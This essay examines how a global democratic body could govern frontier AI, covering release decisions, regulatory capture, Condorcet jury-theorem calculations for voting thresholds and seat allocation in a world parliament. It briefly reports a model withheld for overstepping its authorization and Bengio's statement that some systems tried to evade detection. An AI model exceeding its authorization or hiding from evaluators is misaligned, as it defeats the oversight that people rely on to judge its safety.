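# Designing a global democratic body to govern advanced AI: voting rules, checks and expert advice

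## What such a body would decide, and how it could go wrong

Global governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that an international authority should join companies and national governments in making the most consequential decisions about powerful AI systems. No such authority exists. Proposals range from a panel of scientists that would publish reports to a full world government. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

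The clearest example of such a decision is whether a developer may release a new and very capable system. The American company OpenAI faced this choice twice in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September it said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. On 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list its shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

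Both decisions may have been right, but OpenAI made them alone and had a financial stake in the outcome, and a mistake could have harmed people far beyond its customers. The company partly concedes the point in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain) should exceed human intelligence a question "that society must answer". There is no global procedure for answering it. Who should decide for everyone, by what vote, and on whose advice?

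### The decisions at stake

An authority that controlled only the release of AI systems would miss much of the risk, because release comes late in a system's life. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios in November 2026 that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. Anthropic commented that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the danger.

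The first decision is whether to permit a training run. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes how this control could grow in steps. A developer would at first only notify the regulator of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as the organisers of rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. Nobody knows what a model can do before it exists, so Belfield ties scrutiny to the amount of computation in the training run. The usual threshold in 2024 was 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. OpenAI now favours capability thresholds, which are defined levels of AI ability that trigger a duty, a review or a decision. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a related control, a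 possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

The hard part of deciding on release and withdrawal is setting how serious the evidence of danger must be before the authority may block a model. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Those figures come from Politico's reporting, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld for overstepping its authorization, might well have been allowed under that standard.

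An authority might also decide on the model specification, the document that states how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it should follow. The specification could cover, for example, whether a system should obey a government that orders it to report its user, or what it should tell a child about religion. Companies now settle such questions for users in every country.

A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent, so publishing them is close to irreversible. The body would also have to decide who may hold a copy, whether inspectors may examine one, and how well holders must guard it. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had yet reached the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and only the top two are meant to protect against state spies.

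The last two decisions concern who benefits from AI and who is responsible when it causes harm. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI processors to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The second decision, incident response, covers who must report a failure, how quickly, and who may order a shutdown. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without a common definition, one company may log an event as a near miss while another doesn't log the same kind of event at all.

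### Four degrees of authority

A vote on any of these matters means little until one knows what the body can do with the result.

An advisory body gives findings or recommendations to those who decide. It could report that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its instructions, but OpenAI and the US government would be free to ignore the finding. The UN already has such a body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs.

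A body that sets and verifies standards would write common rules and check, by inspection or technical means, that parties follow them. National governments would still issue the permissions. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would work this way. It borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, and would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. States without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme assumes frontier training will keep needing enormous, visible and expensive data centres. If better algorithms or training spread over many small sites removed that need, inspectors would have much less to inspect. The leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in September 2026 were asking for an international institution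 with roughly this degree of authority, since the text covers standards and verification.

Belfield also describes a joint ownership model that goes further, in which a partnership of the United States, allied states and companies would train frontier models itself. Because the partnership would be the developer, its governing board would vote as an owner on what to build, rather than on whether to license Astra. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single nation. The obvious worry is that those responsible for restraint would also have a product to finish.

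A world state would make laws that bind people and companies everywhere, and enforce them with courts and police. It could then refuse a licence for Astra as an ordinary administrative act, and OpenAI could not move its servers to a friendlier country. But nobody could move away from a mistaken or oppressive ruling either. The same is true to a lesser extent of the weaker bodies, because the harm a bad decision can do grows with the power to enforce it.

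Some analysts doubt that one institution should hold these powers. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. It says that treaties take too long and that different problems call for different members. It also concedes that this arrangement leads to gaps, incoherence, and governments that choose whichever forum suits them. These drawbacks may be tolerable for sharing research, but they seem serious for release decisions, because one lenient jurisdiction is enough for a dangerous model to be released.

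### Ways of deciding badly

Majority error occurs when a majority makes a wrong decision, judged by the facts or by its own aims. For example, delegates might approve a model because it passed every test, only for it to behave differently in use. Bengio told the Security Council meeting that some systems had already attempted to evade detection. Adding voters would not help if they all relied on the same misleading test report. A majority can also err by forbidding a harmless system that would have found new medicines.

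Another failure is majority domination, in which a majority decides in its own favour at the expense of a minority's basic interests. For example, most states might adopt a model specification under which AI systems refuse to discuss a faith practised in only a few small countries. The majority could do this without being wrong about any fact, so better information would not prevent it.

Capture means that a public body comes to serve a company, state or group it should be independent of. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit, because a few firms each have a lot at stake while millions of voters each have very little. Part of his evidence was the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. He found looser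 limits where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. Frontier AI is close to the case his theory fits best, since Belfield estimates that international governance would need to watch five to ten companies.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think scholars diagnose capture too readily. In their view, one has to show that an industry's influence pushed a rule away from the public interest, since the industry's approval of the rule proves little. They also hold that capture comes in degrees and that good institutions can reduce it. Anthropic's draft bill is a useful test of the disagreement. Bot Mutiny reports that it would let AI companies pay the evaluators who examine their models, provided the payment does not depend on the results. An evaluator who hopes for a second contract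 still has a reason to be lenient, and a reader of Stigler would expect a company to propose such a law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the clause justifies closer scrutiny but does not establish capture.

A powerful state, like industry, can capture an international body and use it to preserve its own lead. According to earlier work cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union suspected that the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy would do this. The body's own staff can also steer it toward their interests. If the secretariat's budget rises with the number of models it reviews, its staff have a motive to keep the threshold for review low.

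A regulator that depends on a developer for information can be captured even if nobody acts in bad faith. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations begin assessments inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms disclosed by one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask for the redaction of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so, which is a real protection. A global regulator on similar terms would still know mostly what the developer allowed it to know.

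Deadlock is the failure to decide, usually because a member with a veto, or a group large enough to block, refuses to agree. Its effect depends on what the rules allow when the body makes no decision. Deadlock would block OpenAI from releasing Astra if the company needed the body's permission, but would allow the release if the company could go ahead unless the body objected.

A slow body may reach a sound decision too late for it to matter. OpenAI withheld one Astra model and released the next fifty days later. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, Xinhua reported. At OpenAI's pace, several new models could come out before that deadline.

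### The available checks

Constitution writers have a familiar stock of remedies. Each one has a cost, and several make another failure more likely.

| Check | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority: a required share above one half, such as two-thirds | Error or domination by a narrow majority | A minority can block, so deadlock becomes likelier |
| Veto for certain members | Domination of those members | Deadlock, and no help for members without a veto |
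| Separate chambers that must both agree | Domination by whoever controls one chamber | Time |
| Courts | Decisions beyond the body's powers | Delay, and judges who may not know the technology |
| Protected rights that no ordinary vote can remove | Domination | Rigidity if the drafters chose badly |
| Fixed terms of office | Officials who grow too close to industry or to their own power | Lost experience, and officials with an eye on their next job |
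| Expiry dates for decisions | Errors that outlive the evidence for them | Repeated bargaining over settled questions |
| Independent advice | Error about facts | Influence for advisers whom nobody elected |

Supermajorities, vetoes and second chambers make it harder for a body to act. That is sensible when doing nothing is safe, which is often not the case with frontier AI. A two-thirds rule favours caution if the votes are needed to permit a release, but favours the developer if they are needed to forbid one.

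### Three kinds of advice

Independent advice can address facts, the effects of a policy, or what ought to be done. People in AI policy often mix these. For example, in his November 2026 legislative proposal, quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that he believed it was possible to build AI safely.

Whether anyone can build advanced AI safely is a factual question, and computer scientists can provide evidence on it. Whether a pause is feasible depends on how companies and rival governments would respond to a rule. Economists and political scientists study such responses, though they have little data on anything as unusual as a worldwide pause. Whether a pause is desirable depends on how much danger people should accept for how much benefit, and on who should bear the danger. Greg Casar, a US congressman who wants to ban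 AI too powerful for humans to control, could accept all of Amodei's facts and forecasts and still disagree with him about what is desirable.

Philosophers dispute whether anyone is an expert on that last sort of question in the way a virologist is an expert on viruses. An ethicist can at least point out that a position is inconsistent or ignores somebody's interests. Advice causes trouble when it doesn't separate the different sorts of question. A panel that reports only that a model is "not safe enough" has combined a measurement, a forecast and a judgement about acceptable risk. Delegates then cannot tell which part they would need evidence to reject and which part was theirs to decide. The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in Anthropic's bill has the same problem. Scientists may estimate how many people a model could hurt, but no experiment shows that the threshold should be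 50 rather than 5.

### Equal states, equal persons, or those affected

A body could take good advice, avoid every failure above and still lack legitimacy. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane distinguish two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people believe it does. People sometimes accept rulers who have no good claim to rule and reject institutions that have a strong one. Advocates of a "democratic" AI authority are usually making a claim about the right to rule, and "democratic" covers at least three ideas of who should count equally.

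Under equality of states, each country has one vote, as in the UN General Assembly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same voting power as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The rule protects small countries from large ones. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, appealed to a similar idea at the November summit when she said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

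If every person counted equally, India and China together would hold about a third of the votes. If governments cast those votes for their citizens, some would come from rulers the citizens cannot remove.

The remaining idea gives a say to everyone a decision affects. It sounds the fairest but is the hardest to apply, because who is affected depends on what the body decides, and the electorate has to exist before the vote. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), concluded that the only consistent answer is to include everyone any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everybody. That seems right for decisions about a model that might help someone start a pandemic, and the result is nearly the same as equality of persons. A regional electorate may be enough for decisions about managing a regional pool of processors.

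Counting votes by state rather than by population can reverse a decision. The 97 least populous members of the UN are a majority of its 193 states but have well under a tenth of the world's people, so a majority of states could forbid an AI release that most people would permit.

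## A worked vote on releasing a powerful AI system

Once a body has decided who gets a vote, it must also set how many votes a decision needs. The mathematics of that choice goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how often a majority correctly answers a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. "Is this AI system safe to release?" is not purely a question of that kind, but treating it as one makes it possible to calculate how well different voting rules guard against factual error.

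### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem assumes competence and independence. Competence means that every voter has the same probability *p* of judging correctly, and that *p* is above one half. Independence means that whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. If both assumptions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, write that probability for *n* voters as

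P<sub>n</sub> = Σ C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where *k* is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

In this example, an authority's nine members vote on whether to release a new model. Each member independently judges correctly with probability 0.7, whether the model is safe or unsafe. There are 126 ways to choose five members from nine, and each combination of five right and four wrong has a probability of 0.7<sup>5</sup> × 0.3<sup>4</sup>, so exactly five members are right 17.2% of the time. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine being right shows that the majority is right 90.1% of the time. With three such members, the majority would be right 78.4% of the time, and with 25, about 98%.

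The result reverses when each member is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three members is right 35% of the time, among nine 27%, and among 25 only 15%. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches zero. Even intelligent delegates could be this unreliable. Bengio warned that some systems had tried to evade detection, and a delegate who trusted the test results would do worse than a coin toss on such systems, which are the ones that matter most.

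### How many votes a release should need

Requiring more of the nine members to vote for release makes the body less likely to approve an unsafe model but more likely to refuse a safe one.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving an unsafe model | Chance of approving a safe model | Best rule if a false approval costs this many times a false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 90.1% | 0.4 to 2.3 |
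| 6 | 2.5% | 73.0% | 2.3 to 12.7 |
| 7 | 0.4% | 46.3% | 12.7 to 69 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 19.6% | 69 to 377 |
| 9 | 0.002% | 4.0% | 377 to 2,050 |

The last column assumes that half of the models submitted to the body are safe. It applies a result from Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (1984), which looks for the rule with the highest expected benefit rather than the fewest mistakes. Each vote to approve multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote to refuse divides them by the same number. A vote of six to three leaves a margin of three approvals, so the odds are (7/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 12.7 to 1. Release is worthwhile if those odds exceed the loss from approving an unsafe model divided by the loss from refusing a safe one.

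Suppose a false approval is ten times as harmful as a false refusal. A vote of six to three is then enough to approve a model, but a vote of five to four is not, because it gives odds of only 2.3 to 1 that the model is safe. Counting a false refusal as one unit of loss and a false approval as ten confirms this. Over one safe model and one unsafe one, the expected loss is 1.09 units under the five-vote rule, 0.52 under the six-vote rule, 0.58 under the seven-vote rule and 0.96 under unanimity. Unanimity does badly because it blocks 24 out of 25 safe models.

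For equally competent members, the number of approvals must exceed

n/2 + (ln C − ln S) / (2 ln(p/(1 − p))),

where *C* is the ratio of the two costs and *S* is the odds, before anyone votes, that the model is safe. With a tenfold cost and even odds, this comes to 5.86, which means six votes. If experience showed that nine in ten submitted models were safe, it would come to 4.56, and five votes would do. A body could reasonably require more votes for models that cross a capability threshold than for routine updates, since both the cost of an error and the prior odds differ.

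At ratios above 2,050, even a unanimous vote is too weak to justify release. Nitzan and Paroush treat the general case, in which a decision maker should ignore the advisers altogether if the stakes or the prior odds are lopsided enough. A ratio of 2,050 is not absurdly high for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. Nine people who are each right 70% of the time would provide too little evidence to release such a model under any voting rule.

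### When one approval or one veto is enough

Without a global body, the number of approvals needed is effectively one. If nine countries each had the model and released it whenever their own experts thought it safe, an unsafe model would be released unless all nine judged correctly. If each has an independent 70% chance of judging correctly, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.7<sup>9</sup>, or 96%.

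*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem, which can arise even when nobody is selfish or reckless. In the paper's model, several agents want only the common good, and each estimates the value of an action with some random error. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone. If the action's harm equals the typical error (one standard deviation), the chance that at least one of four agents acts is about half. One of the paper's historical examples is the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism perhaps four governments knew in the late 1970s. All four kept it secret, but staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

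One of their remedies is a majority vote among those able to act, with everyone bound by the result. In their five-agent model, this does nearly as well as knowing the true value. They are less sure who should vote, and they doubt whether it is fair to include a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result. Limiting the vote to countries able to release a frontier model would also exclude those that had chosen not to build one because they thought the technology too dangerous.

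Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical evidence for their principle is mixed, because mavericks have often been right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, centers its dissent on this admission. The objection seems stronger for whistleblowers than for developers, because an employee who reveals that a model failed its tests lets other people judge, while a company that publishes the model's weights has already made the decision for them.

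The curse also applies in reverse under unanimity. Any one member can stop a release, so the nine would block a safe model 96% of the time. The veto held by each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council creates the same problem.

Unanimity may protect less well than the table suggests, because members can reason about one another's votes. A member who privately thinks the model is unsafe can change the outcome only if the other eight approve. In that case, eight approvals against her one doubt would put the odds that the model is safe at 377 to 1. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false refusal, she should still vote to approve. When several members reason this way, an unsafe model can pass even though few members believe it is safe. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made a similar argument about criminal juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998).

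If the threshold reflects the harm from each kind of mistake, a member who doubts the system is safe has no reason to vote against her own judgment. Under the six-vote rule, her vote changes the outcome only when exactly five of the other eight members approve. Counting her own doubt, that leaves five judgments for release and four against, which puts the odds that the system is safe at 2.3 to 1. Those odds are too low for release, so she should vote no, as she believes.

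### When everyone trusts the same report

*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2002) explains that, under Condorcet's assumptions, the reliability of a verdict depends on the voters' competence and the difference between the numbers of votes on each side, not on the size of the group or the percentage in favour. A vote of six to three would then be as convincing as a vote of 98 to 95 among the members of the UN. Most people would hesitate to release a dangerous model on a vote of 98 to 95, and they would be right, because the calculation treats each delegate's vote as independent evidence when many delegates have probably read the same briefing.

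Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann examine this problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Members may still share evidence, concepts and methods, or even a hot and noisy room. A shared influence that misleads one member is likely to mislead the others.

Suppose that one unsafe model in ten comes with a safety report so misleading that all nine members approve it. For the rest, the members judge independently, as before. Under the six-vote rule, the chance of approving an unsafe model becomes 10% + 90% × 2.5%, or about 12.3%, nearly five times the earlier figure. Requiring seven votes lowers it only to 10.4%. A unanimity rule would still block nearly every safe model, and it could not bring the chance below 10%.

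Dietrich and Spiekermann show that the usual repair of the theorem runs into a dilemma. Separating the cases in which members saw good evidence from those in which they saw bad evidence can restore independence, but members are no longer competent in the bad-evidence cases. In the example, their chance of being right in those cases is zero. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace Condorcet's competence assumption with a weaker one, under which circumstances favour the truth more often than they mislead. Larger groups still do better on average, but their reliability levels off below certainty, as the two explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

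Better evidence can raise that limit. Suppose the authority commissions a second report from a team with its own data and test methods, and that this report is also misleading one time in ten. If the reports conflict, members notice and fall back on their own judgement. Both reports are misleading at once only one time in a hundred, and the six-vote rule then approves an unsafe model about 3.5% of the time. This is a much larger improvement than any change of threshold offered, and it doesn't make the body refuse more safe models.

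The gain from a second report depends on the two teams being independent. If both rely on test access and documents that the developer selected, the second report may only repeat the first one's mistakes. A scientific panel that assesses the evidence for delegates may also repeat them if it relies on the same material.

Showing every member both reports works better in this example than protecting independence by having three separate teams each brief three members, even though it uses one team fewer. If each of the three teams misleads its members one time in ten, the six-vote rule still approves an unsafe model 10.9% of the time, because once a team has misled its three members, approval needs only three more mistaken votes. Similarly, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion makes members' sources more alike but usually improves each member's judgement, though it can also spread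 a bad source or a confident error.

### Whether better judges should have more votes

So far all nine members have been equally competent. If they are not, equal votes waste information. Nitzan and Paroush prove that the best weight for a member's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right. A member who is right 90% of the time should have about 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time, enough to outvote two such colleagues but not three. A member who is right half the time should have no vote. These weights depend on skill, whereas international bodies that weight votes usually do so by money or population.

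Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a right not to be imprisoned by jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under incompetent political decisions. He discusses several ways to act on this, including giving better-informed people extra votes and testing voters.

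The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge politics better than others. But in *Democratic Authority* (2008), as Dietrich and Spiekermann summarise it, he argues that nobody can identify those people beyond reasonable doubt, and that anyone shut out of power could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. He does not base his defence of equality on Condorcet's theorem, which he considers "too shaky a basis".

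Measuring competence is harder than the formula suggests. Grofman and colleagues report a method that they compare to marking a true-false exam without an answer key. Under the theorem's assumptions, members who agree more often with the majority are more competent. But in the earlier example of the misleading safety report, a member who saw through the report would disagree with everyone else and so lose voting weight. An AI authority also couldn't easily check its competence scores against later events, because evidence about a model it refused to release might never arrive. The people with the best credentials might also be current or former employees of the companies under review, so weighting votes by competence could help those companies capture the authority.

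*Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, by Porter and Gibbons, challenges equality on different grounds. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, and thought they would insist on equal political liberty, including one person, one vote. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also worry greatly about existential risks, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse into oppression. They argue that voters know little about these risks, have little incentive to think carefully about them, and elect politicians who favour the short term. Since nobody knows which political system handles existential risk best, they conclude that justice should not rule out every undemocratic system in advance. They would let societies experiment, provided that other basic liberties stay in place.

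They answer the jury theorem by arguing that most voters are probably less than 50% likely to be right on questions such as existential risk, and that the correct policy is often not on the ballot. But they do not claim to know that any alternative would do better, and they say that other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, might outweigh theirs.

The case for unequal votes is weaker for a world authority than for a single country. Countries can try different constitutions and compare results, but a single world body would have no counterpart to compare with, and a failed experiment with an existential risk could not be repeated. A nine-member body would also have time to study each model, which an ordinary voter does not. But governments focused on the next election might appoint its members, which could bring back short-term thinking. These points don't prove that equal votes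 are best, but they do mean that an advocate of unequal votes would first need a reliable measure of competence, and nobody has one for decisions about new AI systems.

### What the calculation leaves out

In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems is that one alternative is objectively correct. The worked example fits this assumption because each model was either safe or unsafe. Suppose instead that all nine members agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and a good chance of speeding up cancer research, but five want to release it and four do not. They don't disagree about the facts, so it makes no sense to say that each is right with probability 0.7, and more votes would not bring them closer to an answer.

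The same difficulty arises in choosing the threshold. The formula gives six votes if a false approval is ten times as bad as a false refusal, but the delegates have to judge that ratio themselves. A delegate from a country with many untreated patients might say two, which gives a threshold of five votes, while a delegate who fears a pandemic might say a hundred, which gives eight.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers, but we can use the theorem without settling that. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that a society could agree on a standard beforehand, and voters could then judge whether a particular case meets it. An AI authority might first adopt a limit on acceptable harm, like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, and later vote on whether a given model exceeds it. The second question would be mostly factual, so Condorcet's reasoning would apply to it.

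Other versions of the theorem assume that voters judge only what is good for themselves. Under suitable assumptions, a majority vote then tends to find what is best for most of them, but this doesn't protect the rest. Suppose a release would bring small gains to six of the nine members' countries and seriously harm the other three, and each member votes for what seems best for their own country. If each judges that interest correctly with probability 0.7, the five-vote rule approves the release 67% of the time. If their judgment improves and that probability rises to 0.9, the rule approves it 91% of the time.

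## A world parliament and one person, one vote

Each of the nine members in that example had one vote, regardless of their country's population. In a world parliament, each person would instead have an equal vote in electing the members. If the parliament had power over AI, a majority of its members could permit or forbid the release of a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

### From a consultative assembly to a parliament

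The best-known plan is for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly. According to the UNPA Campaign's *The proposal of a UN Parliamentary Assembly*, it would begin as a mostly consultative body. At first, each country could either send members of its national parliament or hold direct elections. Eventually, all countries would hold direct elections. The assembly might then become a world parliament that could, under certain conditions, work with the UN General Assembly to pass rules that bind everyone.

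The first stage would be legally easy. The Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) relies on Article 22 of the UN Charter, under which the General Assembly could create a consultative body by simple majority, with no veto for the great powers. Binding powers would probably require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify. The legal scholar Rossana Deplano argues in *The parliament of the world?* (2020) that an elected chamber with such powers would change the UN so radically that states would in effect be replacing it.

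Democracy Without Borders, an advocacy group that supports the assembly, has applied the idea to AI. It wants a UN convention on AI, an expert panel to advise on it, and a global authority to carry out inspections, including of military systems. A parliamentary body would supervise all this. Until the UN has a parliamentary assembly, a separate "AI Assembly" would fill that role. The group calls for oversight, scrutiny and democratic input, but leaves open the most important question, which is how much power the AI Assembly would have. It would be a legislature of sorts if it could overturn a licence, but another advisory body if it could only question the inspectors.

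More people favour a world parliament than oppose it, but supporters are not a majority. UNPA Campaign's *Global survey reinforces case for a UN Parliamentary Assembly* (2026) reports a poll that Democracy Without Borders commissioned in 101 countries. In the poll, 40% of respondents favoured a citizen-elected world parliament for global issues, 27% opposed it and 33% were neutral.

Support for a world government depends heavily on how the question describes it. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* covers an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in 17 countries judged different versions of a world government. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Citizens Worldwide (Including Australia) Support a Democratic World Government* reports that 53% of Australians rejected a world government when the question gave no details. A democratic version confined to global issues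 won majorities in every country except the United States, where 45% supported it. That exception is awkward for an AI authority because many of the leading developers are American.

### The case for a world state and the fear of one

In *Global Democracy* (2008), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that war, global injustice and environmental damage call for much more than a consultative assembly: a sovereign world government under a parliament elected by the world's people. Sovereign states can promise to cooperate, but each can break its promise when keeping it goes against its interests, and each knows that the others can do the same. This reasoning also applies to AI, though the book is not about it. A government that expects its rival to keep training more powerful models has a reason to continue too, even if both would prefer to stop. A world government could remove that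 reason by making both stop at once.

Immanuel Kant gave the classic objection to a world state in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred a federation of free states. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

The economist Bryan Caplan worries more that a world despotism would not collapse. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he points out that past totalitarian states had freer and richer neighbours. Their citizens could compare the two ways of life, and some could escape. Their rulers also had to keep up with foreign competitors. A totalitarian world government would face none of this pressure. Caplan guessed a 5% chance that such a government would arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more.

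Caplan's version seems harder to answer. Modern communications have weakened Kant's point about distance, and AI could do much of the surveillance and policing that past dictators needed large numbers of willing people to do. Elections are only a partial safeguard, because a majority can elect a ruler who then abolishes them.

A parliament with power only over AI would be less frightening, since countries would keep their own courts, police and armies, and people could still move from one country to another. But control of the most capable AI might bring control of nearly everything else.

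### How many seats for each country

Even people who agree that everyone should be represented equally have trouble allocating seats on that basis. The UNPA Campaign thinks an assembly works best with 700 to 900 members. With 800, each member would represent about 10 million people, and roughly 100 of the UN's 193 member states have fewer people than that.

The following shares are calculated from the UN's 2024 projections of population in 2025.

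| Rule | India | China | United States | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One person, one vote | 17.8% | 17.2% | 4.2% | 0.007% |
| Votes by square root of population | 4.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 0.09% |

The UNPA Campaign's *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* uses older figures, in which China still had more people than India, but it describes the same problem. Under a strictly proportional rule, the 128 least populous states would together hold about 8% of the seats. The campaign therefore recommends degressive proportionality, under which larger countries get more seats but fewer per person. In the models it cites, China would have 3% to 10% of the seats and India 2.8% to 9%.

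The European Parliament already gives smaller countries more seats per person. Germany has 96 of its 720 seats and Malta has 6, the maximum and minimum that the EU treaty allows (Pukelsheim, 2024, *Composition of the European Parliament*). Each German seat represents about 875,000 people and each Maltese seat about 95,000, so a Maltese citizen has roughly nine times as much representation as a German. This scheme would be harder to apply to the world because national populations differ far more. India has about 150,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, whereas Germany has about 150 times as many as Malta.

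Maaser and Napel trace the mathematical justification for the square-root rule to the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who proposed the rule in 1946 for assemblies in which elected national representatives vote on their citizens' behalf. One citizen's vote matters only if the rest of the country is evenly split. If everyone votes independently, as if by tossing a coin, the chance of an even split falls with the square root of the population. A citizen of a country with 100 times as many people therefore has a tenth of the chance of deciding its vote. To make up for this, the larger country's representative should have ten times the power in the assembly, rather than 100 times.

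Like Condorcet's theorem, the square-root rule depends heavily on voters deciding independently. In *On Penrose's Square-root Law*, Kirsch studies models in which voters influence one another or share a common influence. If a television campaign sways the same percentage of voters in every country, the typical margin of victory grows in proportion to population instead of its square root, which strengthens the case for votes proportional to population. The rule also assumes that each country casts all its votes the same way, which fits government ministers better than elected members of different parties.

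Ministers in the EU Council make most decisions by double majority. A proposal needs the support of at least 55% of member states, and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. At the UN, the same rule would require 107 countries with about 5.35 billion people. India and China have almost exactly 35% of the world's population between them, so they could almost block a decision by themselves. The EU prevents two large countries from doing this by requiring at least four governments to block a proposal. The Global Challenges Foundation's plan would also combine equality between states with equality between people, using weighted votes and separate chambers for governments and citizens.

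A hypothetical vote shows how much the choice of voting rule can matter. Five countries are deciding whether to license a new AI model. Country A, with 900 million people, opposes the licence. Countries B (400 million), C (100 million), D (64 million) and E (36 million) all support it. For a European-style assembly, suppose each country gets five seats plus one for every 20 million people, rounded to the nearest whole seat, with a maximum of 40 seats per country.

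| Rule | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 4 of 5 states | Licensed |
| One person, one vote | 600 million of 1,500 million people | Refused |
| European-style seats | 50 of 90 | Licensed |
| Square root of population | 44 of 74 votes | Licensed |
| Double majority | 80% of states, 40% of people | Refused |

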